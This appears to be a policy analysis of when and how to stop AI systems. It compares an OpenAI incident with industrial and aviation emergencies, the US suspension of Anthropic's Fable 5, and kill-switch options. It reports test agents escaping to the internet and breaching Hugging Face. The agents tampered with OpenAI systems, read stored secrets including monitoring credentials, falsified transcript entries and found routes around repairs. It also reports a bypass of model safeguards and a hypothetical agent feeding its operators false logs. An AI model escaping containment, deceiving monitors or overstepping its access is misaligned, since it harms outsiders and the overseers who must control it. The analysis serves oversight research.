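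Someone probably had some form of authority to stop the run. Advice not to stop an evaluation makes sense only if stopping was an option, and eight days later responders took a whole service offline within hours. But OpenAI hasn't published who could have given the order on 27 June or why the responders advised against stopping. Its plan to clarify who may pause or end such activity also suggests that this was less clear than it should have been. Whoever had the authority probably didn't use it because they didn't understand what the signal meant.

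Part of the reason is that different people had different pieces of the evidence. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were reaching the internet, but only one team knew. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of the message board. They therefore treated the problem as a software weakness. They closed it, rebuilt the service (which happened to wipe the message board) and restarted the evaluations.

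If they had known that agents had been getting out since May, they would have had reason to expect the agents to look for another way out. Requiring two people to approve a restart would have helped only if one of them had heard from the team that saw the agents in May.

### Where the time went

Of the five stages of response, detection and recognition took almost all the time, and deciding took little. Agents took control of the internal service on the evening of 26 June. OpenAI opened a security incident on the evening of 5 July, nearly nine days later, and responders brought a rebuilt service online less than five and a half hours after that.

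Detection took even longer after the restart, with eleven and a half days between the agents' return to the internet and the alert of 19 July. The monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on these evaluations. The agents set off the alert by tampering with OpenAI's own systems, not by attacking Hugging Face.

After that alert, responders took five hours and 34 minutes to start stopping the runs. Within the first three hours, an agent read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes that these included credentials for the monitoring tool itself. Under OpenAI's later 30-minute rule, staff would have had to pause the activity by 13:03, even if notifying them had taken another half hour. The agent read the secrets at 14:43, so a pause by that deadline would have prevented this if it covered the right runs.

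Both times, there was only weak evidence that the measures had worked. On 6 July agents tried three times to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service and failed, which would have reassured anyone checking the repair. Two days later agents found a route that the repair did not cover. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down every job that used the family of models behind the attack, but on 29 July they found another version and shut it down too.

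OpenAI dates its first containment measures to 20 July, when responders blocked new runs and cut the research environment's connections to the internet. The 19th is also defensible because, according to OpenAI's own log, responders began stopping active runs that afternoon.

### What neither investigation settles

Nearly everything known about the human decisions comes from OpenAI, which has the most to lose from them. The company was inconsistent about how much to concede, writing in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response and in a blog post published the same day that they "should have" done so.

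The METR investigation can't fill this gap, because it provides good independent evidence of what the agents did but not of what the staff knew. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices and mainly studied the period from 7 to 13 July. The agreed scope left out the May sightings, the events of 19 July, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and how the company had investigated.

Even the evidence about the agents has limits. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most too long for a person to read, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They found mistakes in its work and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Agents had also falsified some entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts, apparently as small tests.

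Twenty-nine members of Congress wrote to OpenAI on 10 August to ask when it could have halted the incident, what rules it had for escalating such events and whether staff had followed them (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). OpenAI published its technical report 16 days later. In it, OpenAI gave a timeline that partly answers the first question, but did not say whether staff had followed the rules then in force.

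California's attorney general takes a harsher view of the staff's inaction. The state's suit, filed on 16 November, accuses OpenAI of ignoring obvious signs that its agents had escaped (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also alleges that company officials admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

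The two sides disagree about whether staff understood the danger when they carried on. If they did, OpenAI needs different incentives or an outsider who can overrule it. If they didn't, it needs better training and a way for teams to tell each other what they discover. The messages that responders exchanged on 27 June might settle the question, but OpenAI has not published them.

### Piper Alpha: the neighbours kept pumping

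Some people recognise an emergency and still don't stop the system. On the night of 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British North Sea. According to the government's statement to Parliament on the report of Lord Cullen's public inquiry (Hansard, 1990), 167 men died.

Two nearby platforms, Claymore and Tartan, sent their oil ashore through a pipeline they shared with Piper Alpha. While they kept pumping, the pressure in that line could drive more oil into the fire. British law made each platform's installation manager responsible for safety on board, and the job included the power to stop production. Claymore's manager learned of the emergency within minutes of the first explosion, and a subordinate urged him to shut down. He kept the oil flowing for most of an hour while he tried to reach the company's managers in Aberdeen. Cullen found that the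 managers of both platforms were badly prepared for an emergency on a connected platform.

Road Safety Education Victoria's teaching text *SS4U Module 1 Tutorial case study Piper Alpha* blames company pressure to maintain production. That fits with the calls to Aberdeen. The manager had the authority to shut down but did not feel free to use it alone, and a manager who expects to answer for an expensive shutdown has good reason to want a superior to share the decision.

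It is uncertain how many lives an earlier shutdown would have saved. The high-pressure gas pipelines connected to Piper Alpha already held enough gas to burn for hours, and the first burst about 20 minutes after the initial explosion. The time in which a shutdown could have helped was probably much shorter than the hour Claymore's manager took.

On Piper Alpha itself, the explosion wrecked the control room and the chain of command collapsed. Most of the crew gathered in the living quarters to wait for instructions. The platform's manager had full authority to order them off but never did, and Cullen concluded that more men would have lived if the manager had taken the initiative. Many of the 61 survivors got out by ignoring the procedure and climbing down or jumping into the sea.

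### Deepwater Horizon: two people in command

On Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, it was unclear who had authority. An installation manager was in charge while the rig was connected to a well, and the captain was in charge when it was moving and in an emergency. The crew therefore had to agree that there was an emergency before they knew who commanded them. The U.S. Coast Guard (2011) and the federal offshore regulator together investigated the disaster of 20 April 2010, which killed 11 workers. Ships and Oil's *deepwater horizon part 3* notes that the investigators almost immediately identified this dual command as a subject of their inquiry.

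The stop in this case was an emergency disconnect, a button meant to seal the well and release the rig from it. BP's internal investigation and the presidential commission on the spill give similar timelines. Drilling fluid spilled onto the rig floor at about 9:40 p.m., and gas exploded at about 9:49. At about 9:56 Chris Pleasant, who supervised the seabed equipment, pressed the button on the bridge. Pleasant testified that the captain had told him to calm down and that they were not disconnecting. According to other testimony, someone objected that a disconnect needed the installation manager's approval.

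Pleasant pressed the button anyway, but the rig stayed connected, probably because the explosions had already damaged the link to the seabed. The seven minutes of confusion on the bridge may not have changed the outcome, since the disconnect was certain to work only in the nine minutes before the explosion. BP's investigators found that for about 40 minutes before the fluid spilled, the crew had failed to recognise that oil and gas were entering the well. As at OpenAI, slow recognition took up more time than confusion over command.

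Unclear responsibility had also affected earlier decisions. Energy Voice reports that investigators found that two BP managers were in conflict and that roles for key decisions were poorly defined, on a job more than $58 million over budget. Those findings are about how BP ran the well and don't cover who could disconnect the rig from it.

### Two stops that people remember as fast

Shortly before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee in Colonial Pipeline's control room found a ransom note on a company computer. Colonial's pipeline carried nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company's chief executive, Joseph Blount, told the Senate a month later that the employee had alerted the control-room supervisor, who ordered the entire pipeline shut down. Staff began the shutdown at about 5:55 and confirmed at 6:10 that all 5,500 miles had stopped. Blount said that staff already had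 the authority to stop work they thought unsafe, so they did not need his permission.

Colonial halted the pipeline to keep the malicious software out of the systems that controlled it, and its investigators found no sign that the software had reached them. The halt still wasn't a false stop, because the intrusion was real and nobody could know at 5:55 how far it had spread. But the pipeline stayed shut for five days, drivers panicked and thousands of petrol stations ran dry. In 2022 the federal pipeline regulator proposed fining Colonial nearly $1 million, partly for failing to prepare for a manual restart.

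Colonial may also have had a financial motive for stopping. CNN reported at the time that Colonial's billing system was down and that the company worried about how to charge customers. If that influenced the decision, stopping cost Colonial less than it seems, and the case is weaker evidence that people with authority will accept a large loss.

The grounding of US air traffic on 11 September 2001 is the more famous example. Ben Sliney was working his first day as national operations manager at the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) command centre. He has recalled that when he took the job, he asked what the limits of his authority were and was told there were none. According to *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004), the centre stopped all take-offs nationwide at about 9:25 a.m. At 9:42 it learned from the news that an aircraft had hit the Pentagon, and three minutes later Sliney ordered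 every aircraft in the air to land at the nearest airport. Nobody had given such an order before. About 4,500 aircraft landed safely. The transportation secretary, Norman Mineta, later testified that he had ordered the planes down, but the Commission credits the command centre.

Sliney acted quickly once he learned that the Pentagon had been hit, but by then 42 minutes had passed since the second aircraft hit the World Trade Center, and three of the four hijacked aircraft had crashed. The landing order was still sensible, since nobody knew how many more hijackers there might be, but the Commission could not identify any attack that it prevented.

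The FAA handled another decision that morning much worse. At 9:49 someone at the command centre asked FAA headquarters whether to consider requesting fighter aircraft for United 93, the fourth hijacked flight. The official on the line didn't know and said everybody had just left the room. When United 93 crashed at 10:03, headquarters had still not asked the military for help with it. The emergency and much of the information were the same as for the landing order, but nobody on that call had the authority to decide.

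### Does clear authority produce timely stops?

| Case | Who had authority beforehand | What they had to go on | Time until the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 27 June 2026 | Unpublished, though on-call staff could at least advise a stop | Unusual activity by test agents | Eight days, and then only one service |
| Claymore, 1988 | The installation manager | An emergency on a connected platform | Most of an hour |
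| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | The manager or the captain, depending on whether there was an emergency | Fluid on the rig floor, then explosions | 16 minutes, probably too late to work |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | The control-room supervisor | A ransom note | About 55 minutes to begin and 15 to finish |
| US air traffic, 2001 | The national operations manager | Two crashes in New York, then a third at the Pentagon | 22 minutes to stop take-offs, 42 to order landings |

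Clear authority does not guarantee a timely stop. Claymore's manager had the authority, knew about the emergency and still waited. There is better evidence that unclear authority causes delay. People on Deepwater Horizon's bridge argued about permission, and FAA headquarters never decided about the fighters. But no one can show that a quicker decision would have prevented either disaster.

Colonial's shutdown was celebrated, though it took a little longer from warning to completion than the delay that made Claymore's manager notorious. Colonial's supervisor had more time than he needed because the attackers had not reached the pipeline's controls, while Claymore's manager had perhaps 20 minutes.

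The clarity of the warning seems to matter at least as much as authority. Both fast stops followed signals that hardly needed interpreting: the ransom note at Colonial and the second crash in New York. The responders at OpenAI had an odd pattern of network activity, and the crew of Deepwater Horizon had pressure readings that they explained away. Waiting for a clear signal is risky, though, because an attack has usually made progress by then. Colonial's attackers had been inside the company's network for about a week before they left the note.

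People may also stop a system sooner when the harm would fall on them or their company. Colonial's supervisor was protecting Colonial's own pipeline, whereas Claymore's manager would have halted his own production to help men on another platform. OpenAI's responders would have interrupted their company's evaluation partly to protect outsiders whom they had no reason to think about. This explanation matches the earlier calculation, in which a developer that bears a tenth of the harm waits for stronger evidence. But five cases are too few to separate it from the other explanations, and Deepwater Horizon doesn't fit it, since the people who hesitated there were on the burning rig.

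### The trouble with famous accidents

These cases are famous because they ended badly or dramatically. When an engineer stops a machine in time and nothing happens, no one holds an inquiry. A collection of disasters can therefore make a precaution look ineffective even if it often works.

Suppose there are 10,000 emergencies, and in 9,000 of them someone has clear authority to stop the system. Suppose also that people stop it in time in 90% of those 9,000 emergencies, but in only 60% of the other 1,000.

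| | Emergencies | Stopped in time | Late stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear authority | 9,000 | 8,100 | 900 |
| Unclear authority | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |

Clear authority cuts the rate of late stops from 40 percent to 10 percent, but someone who studied only the 1,300 late stops might conclude that it doesn't help, because authority was clear in 69 percent of them. Adding famous successes doesn't solve the problem, because the successes people remember are also unusual. Cases like Claymore can prove that authority sometimes fails, but not how often.

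To answer this question, one needs records of ordinary days, and aviation has some. An approach to a runway is unstable if, for example, the aircraft is too fast or too high when it gets close to the ground. Airlines generally require pilots to go around in that case, meaning to break off the approach and try again. Pilots may do so without asking anyone, and many airlines promise not to punish them for it. Tzvetomir Blajev and William Curtis reported in a study for the Flight Safety Foundation, *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (2017), that pilots go around in only about 3 percent of unstable approaches.

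This is much stronger evidence than another accident report, because it includes all the flights on which nothing happened. It also suggests why authority goes unused. Nearly all unstable approaches end in a safe landing, so pilots learn that they can ignore the rule. A go-around uses fuel and time and has risks of its own, and experienced pilots may be right that many of these landings are safe enough. But the same experience makes it harder for them to recognise an approach that is too dangerous to continue.

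On-call staff who watch AI agents are in a similar position if most of the misbehaviour they see causes no harm. An AI company could measure the effect by counting the alerts that staff confirmed as real and calculating what share of them led to a stop. OpenAI's decision on 27 June would be one case in that count, and the others would show whether it was a lapse or the usual practice.

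## Do government emergency powers stay within limits?

People who may stop a system often don't use that power, but the usual fear about governments is that officials will act on thin evidence and keep the power after the danger has passed. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that in June 2026 the US government became the first to force a frontier model out of general use. Letters and testimony that have since become public show what limits applied.

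### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, for finding and repairing software weaknesses. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release.

Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials that Amazon's researchers had got past those safeguards, according to media reports summarised in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power.

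| Date in June and July 2026 (Eastern time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials contacted Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw both models |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's order arrived |
| 12 June, late evening | Anthropic announced that it was disabling both models for everyone |
| 26 June | Commerce let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
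| 30 June | Commerce withdrew the order |
| 1 July | Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to the public |

The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality.

Accounts differ on how long Anthropic had to comply. Two law firms' commentaries, Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) and one by HSF Kramer (2026), say the company had 90 minutes to obey the order. Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026), which relays reporting by Axios, gives a more detailed account. In that account, Anthropic received a 90-minute ultimatum after the 1 p.m. call, not backed by a legal order. Almost three hours after the ultimatum expired, it received an order that took effect immediately. The 90-minute figure comes from a source familiar with the company's side.

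### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, gave the government's version the next day. According to Tom's Hardware, he wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a way past the guardrails separating the consumer model from the unrestricted one. He said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the government had then acted "reluctantly". Officials told Politico that the order was a last resort after hours of asking for cooperation.

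The danger officials described was serious. Anthropic itself rates Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models in his letter to the company, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An official told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that the models had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass, but it could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it.

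Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, describes a narrow bypass. The company had seen a demonstration that revealed a few minor, known weaknesses, and found that other public models could detect them without any bypass. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports fuller tests of Amazon's findings, in which several weaker models found the same weaknesses and every model tested could write the one piece of attack code that Fable had produced. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time.

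Anthropic and the officials were partly answering different questions. Anthropic asked what this bypass had yielded, and its tests are good evidence that an attacker could have got the same elsewhere. Officials also had to worry about what the next bypass might yield, because the same guardrails restricted access to Mythos's abilities. One narrow bypass is only weak evidence that the guardrails would fail more widely, but Anthropic itself thinks someone will probably find a universal bypass eventually.

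Nearly all the published technical evidence comes from Anthropic or from people it consulted. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who sits on one of Commerce's advisory committees, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she calls the order "heavy-handed and hasty". The government published no assessment while the order was in force. The order looks like a false stop on this evidence, but the evidence is one-sided.

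They also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to act. Anthropic says officials cited a national security threat without giving details, and that it asked what the threat was so it could fix it. The officials may have taken its questions as a refusal, since it kept the model running while it asked them. California's proposed power would depend on such a refusal. The June dispute suggests that a refusal can be as hard to establish as a danger, unless officials put the request and its deadline in writing.

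### Whether using a model is an export

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls which sensitive technologies US companies may send abroad. It can send a company an "is informed" letter, which privately tells the company that certain transactions now need a licence. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Those letters concerned particular customers, whereas the June letter applied to foreign nationals everywhere, including those working at Anthropic, because the rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country.

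Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a rule that lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries. The other is a section of the 2018 act that covers interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before.

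Both grounds assume that letting somebody use a model is an export, which is doubtful. Fable's weights never left the servers; a customer abroad sent a question and received an answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat such an exchange as a release of the model's technology. The bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software generally fell outside its rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend those rules to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the bureau lacked the power to regulate it.

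Commerce could argue that access to a model may gradually give the technology away, because a rival can ask it huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, adds that an answer that helps somebody build a cyberweapon might itself count as controlled technology, and finds the government's authority plausible. But the order also blocked harmless answers, which that argument doesn't cover. Even if the bureau could control access, a rule about military intelligence in a few countries is an odd basis for cutting off a law-technology firm's staff in Canada.

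### The order against four tests

A well-limited emergency order would state the standard it applies, show evidence that the case meets that standard, expire on a fixed date and be open to review by someone independent of the official who issued it. The June order did badly on all four requirements.

| Test | On 12 June | By 30 June |
|---|---|---|
| Stated standard | Phrases from the law, without an explanation of how the models met them | No published standard for future models |
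| Evidence shown | Only verbal evidence, according to Anthropic | Anthropic and the government had reviewed Amazon's report together |
| Time limit | None | Withdrawn after 18 days, with a right to reimpose |
| Independent review | None beforehand | A customer's lawsuit and questions from Congress |

Nolan reports that an official told Axios that no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos, and that any future model that did would have to go through the government before release. Commerce could have made this a usable standard by publishing it along with a way to measure the level. In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick what evidence the decision had required, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, what would lead the department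 to lift the order, and who would decide.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, gave a House committee a partial answer in July. Kessler testified that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce. Anthropic says the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. If so, the government's own testers rated the original safeguards more highly than the order implied, though they may have reached that view only after 12 June.

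The restrictions were to last "until further notice", in Lutnick's words (Bloomberg, carried by News Times, 2026). They ended because the two sides negotiated. When Commerce restored access for some organisations on 26 June, it kept the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios reports in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Under the letter of 30 June, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce may reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or the company breaks its promises. Spencer Fane points out that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing it and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

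The order has also kept some pressure on companies since it ended. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine powerful models before release, and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the scheme. Companies that remember the later order may no longer treat the scheme as voluntary.

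Review was the weakest of the four. Kessler said that no other department had reviewed the order and that none had to. Ordinary export licence applications go to the State, Defense and Energy departments, so a company's request to give one foreign customer access would have faced more scrutiny than the order requiring it to ask.

The 2018 act also exempts export control decisions from the usual procedure for challenging an agency in court, so a challenger has to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the constitution. Anthropic chose to negotiate rather than sue. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the order a week later.

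Review might have settled the suspicion that the June order was connected to Anthropic's earlier quarrel with the Pentagon. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. Sacks denied any connection. But Fortune (2026) reports that in late August a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. The ruling concerned a different department and power, so it doesn't prove that Commerce had the same motive. It does show that an independent judge can examine the government's motives, although here that took about six months.

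### What users lost

Anthropic described Fable as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Both models disappeared overnight from systems in finance, healthcare and infrastructure, according to The State of AI. The British MP Al Carns said UK hospitals had been using Fable. Anthropic's other models kept working, so many customers had an alternative. Legion told the court that the harm to its business was "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), though plaintiffs have an incentive to describe harm in strong terms.

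Some of the people who lost access were working against the danger that worried the government. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that the organisations with Mythos 5 used it for defence, and that allied countries were relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. Within two days, more than 80 security executives and experts had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Moussouris argued that attackers could use foreign and open-weight models, which US export controls can't restrict. Nobody seems to have measured how many weaknesses went unrepaired because of the order, or how many attacks it prevented.

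The order may have slowed the repair. Rozenshtein warned that a control covering Anthropic's foreign employees could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Commerce did not exempt those employees until 26 June.

The Commerce Department restored the less restricted model first. Reuters reported that more than 100 organisations regained Mythos 5 on 26 June, while Fable stayed off. That order makes sense if the danger depends mainly on who is using a model. If the department had already had a list of these defenders on 12 June, it could have cut off the public and left them connected.

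Some of the order's drawbacks remained after it ended. Anthropic's new filter blocks more harmless requests than the old one and passes them to an older model. Some users complained that Fable was worse when it returned.

### Fifty years of declared emergencies

The June order used permanent export law and needed no declaration of emergency, so the main US safeguard against emergencies that never end, the National Emergencies Act of 1976, did not apply to it. Little recounts that a Senate committee formed in 1973 had found four outdated emergencies still in effect. The oldest was Franklin Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933. The committee also listed about 470 provisions of federal law that gave the executive extra powers in an emergency.

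The National Emergencies Act ended the four emergencies then in force and set rules for new ones. The president must announce an emergency publicly, and it lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Congress can also vote to end it. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* reports 48 still in force, and other recent counts are slightly higher. The oldest is the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979. Presidents have renewed it every year since, most recently in November 2025, according to the Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026). The yearly deadline is a weak limit because the president, who holds the emergency powers, also decides whether to renew the emergency.

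Congress could originally end an emergency without the president's consent. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down that kind of procedure in another case, and since 1985 a vote to end an emergency has gone to the president, who may veto it. In 2019 both houses voted twice to end Donald Trump's emergency at the Mexican border. Trump vetoed both resolutions, and Congress lacked the two-thirds majorities to override him. A president can therefore keep an emergency going with the support of 34 senators, whereas under Ackerman's plan a minority could eventually end one. Congress has ended one emergency by its own vote, the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, and President Biden, who had planned to end it a month later, signed the resolution.

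Courts have done more to limit what governments may do in an emergency than to review whether an emergency exists. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Harry Truman from seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson warned in that case that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) opens its argument for reining in the current president with that line.

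The Court set another limit in February 2026, when it ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the legal basis for most current emergencies, does not authorise tariffs. The judges interpreted the statute and did not decide whether there was a real emergency. By then importers had been paying the tariffs for about a year, and in June customs officials were still preparing later phases of the refund system, as Husch Blackwell (2026) reports. Refunds make up for most of what importers lost, even when they come late, but a late ruling on an AI shutdown would do much less for a business that had closed in the meantime, or for a hospital's patients.

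### When officials deserve the benefit of the doubt

Most of the about 50 US emergencies are the legal basis for sanctions on foreign governments, armed groups and criminals, and Congress has generally been content to leave them in place, so the total makes the record look worse than it is. From 2001 to 2018 even the ordinary US export rules were based on a declared emergency, because Congress had let the earlier export statute lapse. An emergency may last a long time only because legislators would rather not write a permanent law.

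Some emergencies are also real, and officials sometimes know things they can't publish. Posner and Vermeule's case for deference applies fairly well to the first hours of 12 June. If the bypass was serious, publishing the details would have shown attackers how to use it. Mayer Brown criticizes the order's scope but accepts that the concern about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis in the public record. Anthropic had kept Mythos from general release because of its hacking abilities, and Amodei had argued days earlier that governments should be able to block dangerous models.

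Deference is easier to justify for a short stop than for a long one, because a short stop can be worth ordering on weaker evidence. Suppose a worldwide stop costs customers $20 million a day, and a serious bypass would allow $1 billion of harm. A one-day stop is worth ordering if the chance that the bypass is serious exceeds about 2 percent, provided that officials use the day to find out whether it is and extend the stop if so. An 18-day stop costs $360 million, so ordering it all at once is worthwhile only if that chance exceeds about 36 percent.

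Finding out did not have to take 18 days. Anthropic said on the first evening that it had compared the bypass with what other public models could do, and government testers could probably have repeated the comparison within days. Commerce could have ordered a 72-hour stop, with any extension requiring approval from someone outside the department. Secrecy would not have prevented that outside review, because judges can read classified documents in private and the four House members had offered to hear the evidence in a classified meeting.

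## Can a stop order be carried out, and can it be undone?

Even if a judge has approved a 72-hour stop, whoever carries it out must control something the AI system can't work without. A company that has stopped a system may also need to replace it with an older version, or cancel the stop if it was a mistake.

### Five places to intervene

An AI agent needs electricity, chips, a building to house the chips, a network connection, a running model, and permission to use other people's tools. Feldgoise and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in November 2026, call the places where someone can cut these off intervention levels. Measures at each level can be narrow or broad. For example, a network operator can block one address or disconnect many, and a data centre can switch off one chip or the whole building.

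The speeds below are rough estimates. They assume that somebody has already decided to act and has reached the right person.

| Level | Who controls it | Likely speed | What else it disables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and credentials | The customer and the owners of the tools | Seconds to minutes, for credentials they know about | Other jobs that use the same credentials |
| Model service | The developer, or a cloud provider that hosts the model | Seconds to minutes with a tested mechanism | Every customer of the model, unless the provider can separate them |
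| Network | The data centre and its internet carriers | Minutes for one connection, perhaps days for every route | Everything else on the blocked connections |
| Data centre | Its operator | Minutes if the operator is willing, days or longer if a court must order it | Other companies' computers in the building |
| Hardware and power | The owner of the chips, or the electricity utility | Minutes for one machine, perhaps a day or more for a site with generators | The whole site, and possibly some of its neighbours |

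Withdrawing an agent's credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let it into other systems, usually does the least damage. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product called Agent Kill Switch that halts an agent and then blocks its credentials. According to Axios, the company promises that the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it. But an operator can block only the credentials it knows about, and Colgan and colleagues point out that agents in tests have already obtained others. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress on 15 September, would have the US standards agency NIST write guidance on controlling agents. McEachran (2026) reports in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that Representative Josh Gottheimer, speaking in support of the bill, complained that nobody can see the agents in their networks or verify who built them.

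Stopping the model service doesn't require a list of credentials. OpenAI's Control Room can do it within 35 seconds, though only on the company's own research computers. But a provider may be unable to cut off some customers without cutting off all of them, as happened with the US order of June 2026.

Whoever runs the building can easily cut its network connection, but this is hard to do from outside. Colgan and colleagues note that officials would have to reach many private companies to block every route, and that missing one could defeat the effort. A disconnected agent can still damage whatever it can reach inside the building, and staff who work remotely lose access.

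Manufacturers could build a stop into the chips. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI safety research at the University of California, Berkeley, described to Hall a chip that would halt unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a similar operating licence for chips in 2024. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill switches and limits on the connections between machines among the controls that could apply at data centres.

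Nobody has to reach a machine with this kind of chip to stop it. But a fault in the signal could halt every computer that depends on it, including a hospital's. The think tank also thought that existing versions needed stronger protection against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and that countries would have to cooperate to put the mechanism in all advanced chips. Replacing the chips already in use would take years, so this is a plan for future emergencies.

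### When cutting the power would make sense

An October 2026 study by Colgan and colleagues for Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab sets out six escalating responses: monitoring, revoking credentials, shutting down the model, shutting down the building, forcing network companies to disconnect it, and cutting off grid power. Cutting the power, the remedy most people think of first, comes last because it is the least precise and the most costly.

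The study focuses on emergencies of medium severity, in which a moderately capable agent runs on hardware people can identify but its developer can't shut it down. One of the earlier steps should work in a smaller incident, and officials might ignore the legal obstacles if civilisation were threatened.

In the study's example, a medium-sized firm licenses a developer's model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs the resulting agent in a data centre where several companies rent space. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the defenders can respond. The firm can't revoke all the agent's credentials because the agent has created more under the firm's billing account, and nobody has a complete list. The developer can't help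 because the licence gave it no control over the adapted agent or the machines. The firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong because the agent feeds it false logs.

The data centre's operator could still switch off the machines. Cutting the power is worth considering if the operator refuses, doesn't answer or has lost control, and nobody can block the network in time.

Colgan and colleagues give four reasons the earlier steps might fail: the developer is unwilling to act, it is unable to, the agent has turned the company's own systems against it, or people can't agree quickly enough that they have lost control. If each happened independently in one emergency in ten, all four would happen together in one in 10,000. But the researchers argue that a capable agent would try to cause all four by deceiving or threatening the people who could stop it, which is a good reason not to multiply the probabilities.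 The agent might not succeed, though. In July 2026, OpenAI could still stop its agents once staff understood what they were doing.

An order to cut the power could also fail. The study identifies five ways this could happen, including difficulty finding the agent, backup power on the site, and uncertainty about the law and about which institution should act. Finding the agent is hard partly because running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could host an agent are smaller, less visible and more numerous than those where a developer could have trained it.

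### What happens when a data centre loses the grid

At 07:56 on 22 July 2026, a high-voltage line in the area of Dominion, a Virginia utility, had a fault. Nearby data centres switched to their own backup power without being told to. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, puts the total at about 3,800 megawatts, the largest such transfer on the grid that PJM runs across much of the eastern United States. Similar events happened there in July 2024 and February 2025.

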